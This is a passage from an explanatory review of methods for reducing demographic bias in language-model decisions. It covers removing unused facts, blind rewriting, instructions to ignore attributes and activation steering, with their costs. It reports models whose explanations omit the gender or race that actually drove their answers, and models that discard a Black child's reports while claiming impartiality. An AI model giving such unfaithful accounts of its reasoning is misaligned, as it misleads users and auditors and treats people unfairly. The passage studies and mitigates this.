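*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to name the attribute beforehand. In its example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose the woman about three-quarters of the time, and still mostly did so after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

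In this method, the model answers the question and explains its answer. A second model then lists the facts in the question and removes those the explanation didn't rely on. The first model answers the shortened question in a fresh context. If the original explanation didn't cite gender, the shortened question no longer mentions gender.

Luo and colleagues first tested this on questions to which a user had added a hint about the answer. They calculated the correlation between how much each part of the prompt affected the answer and how often the explanation cited it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.27 with the plain prompt, 0.48 when an instruction told the model to ignore the user's opinion, and 0.87 with the hint removed. For Gemma-4-12B, the correlations were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.92.

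The results were weaker on 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, where the influences are less obvious. Removal raised the correlation from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.73 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, it also cut the number of influential facts missing from the explanations from 12 to 6. The number didn't fall for Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different facts each time it answered the same question, so the method kept removing different facts and created new hidden influences.

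These scores measure whether explanations match answers, not fairness between groups. If a model's explanation includes a preference for hiring a woman, the gender would stay in the text. The method also deletes any useful fact that the explanation leaves out, and Luo and colleagues warn that removing one fact can change the meaning of others.

### Cost, lost information and remaining traces

Telling the model to ignore the attribute adds a sentence to a single call. Getting a blind answer takes two calls, one to redact the text and one to decide. Without the change of style, Zhang and colleagues' system also takes two, plus the small detection model. The removal method takes about five. OOC prompting with three repetitions takes nine, and a tenth if the model has to guess S. For a hiring decision, ten calls are cheap compared with an hour of a recruiter's time, but they could be too slow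 or expensive for a system that moderates millions of comments.

A less visible problem with instructions is that a model told to ignore who someone is may also ignore what that person says. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured this with a game in which the model has to work out whether coloured chips come from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. The model is shown one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model then rates the participant's reliability from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 means the report provides no information, because the participant would be right only half the time. The reports were actually true 80% of the time.

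The researchers ran 6,600 sessions with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, varying only the description of the participant. The models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions with no description, 77% when the participant was described as a Black boy at elementary school, and 17% for a white boy. When the description gave only race, the widest gap for any model was between 46% and 9%. The models often justified this as impartial and wrote that they were not using the person's race or age.

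Instructions made the problem worse. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the share they discarded, and telling them to treat the descriptions as irrelevant led them to discard most reports, even from participants with no description. Arnold and colleagues didn't test rewriting, but the prompt without a description is what a good rewriter would produce, and the models used the report in most of those sessions.

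An audit that looks only at average trust could miss the problem, because the models gave slightly higher trust ratings to the Black participants they did rate. Suppose a model discards 40% of Black participants' reports and rates the rest at 0.8, and discards 10% of white participants' reports and rates the rest at 0.7. If each discarded report counts as 0.5, both groups average 0.68. Anyone comparing an instruction with a rewrite should therefore count refusals and non-answers separately for each group.

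Rewriting can lose information in a different way, by deleting a fact needed for the decision, such as the sex of a patient whose symptoms mean different things in men and women. This loss is at least easy to find by comparing the redacted text with the original, whereas an instruction to ignore the attribute leaves no redacted text to compare.

The greater weakness of rewriting is that it can leave indirect clues to the attribute. Zhang and colleagues dealt only with identities that users stated outright, and Christian and Mazor's templates contained no hobbies, colleges or dialect chosen to suggest a group. Real résumés often contain such clues. A copy with the applicant's stated race removed still suggests it if it lists Howard University, a historically Black university. For such texts, the near-perfect results from templates without these clues are an upper limit.

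Karvonen and Marks tried a remedy that doesn't require finding every cue. Using a separate set of texts, they calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between Black and white people, and between men and women. While the model judged real résumés, they adjusted its activity to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even when a college was the only cue to race. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models.

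This takes no extra calls, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models don't have. They can still redact the text and ask for the decision in a fresh context. They can then compare the blind decisions for equally qualified people from each group to see whether the remaining traces of the attribute matter.
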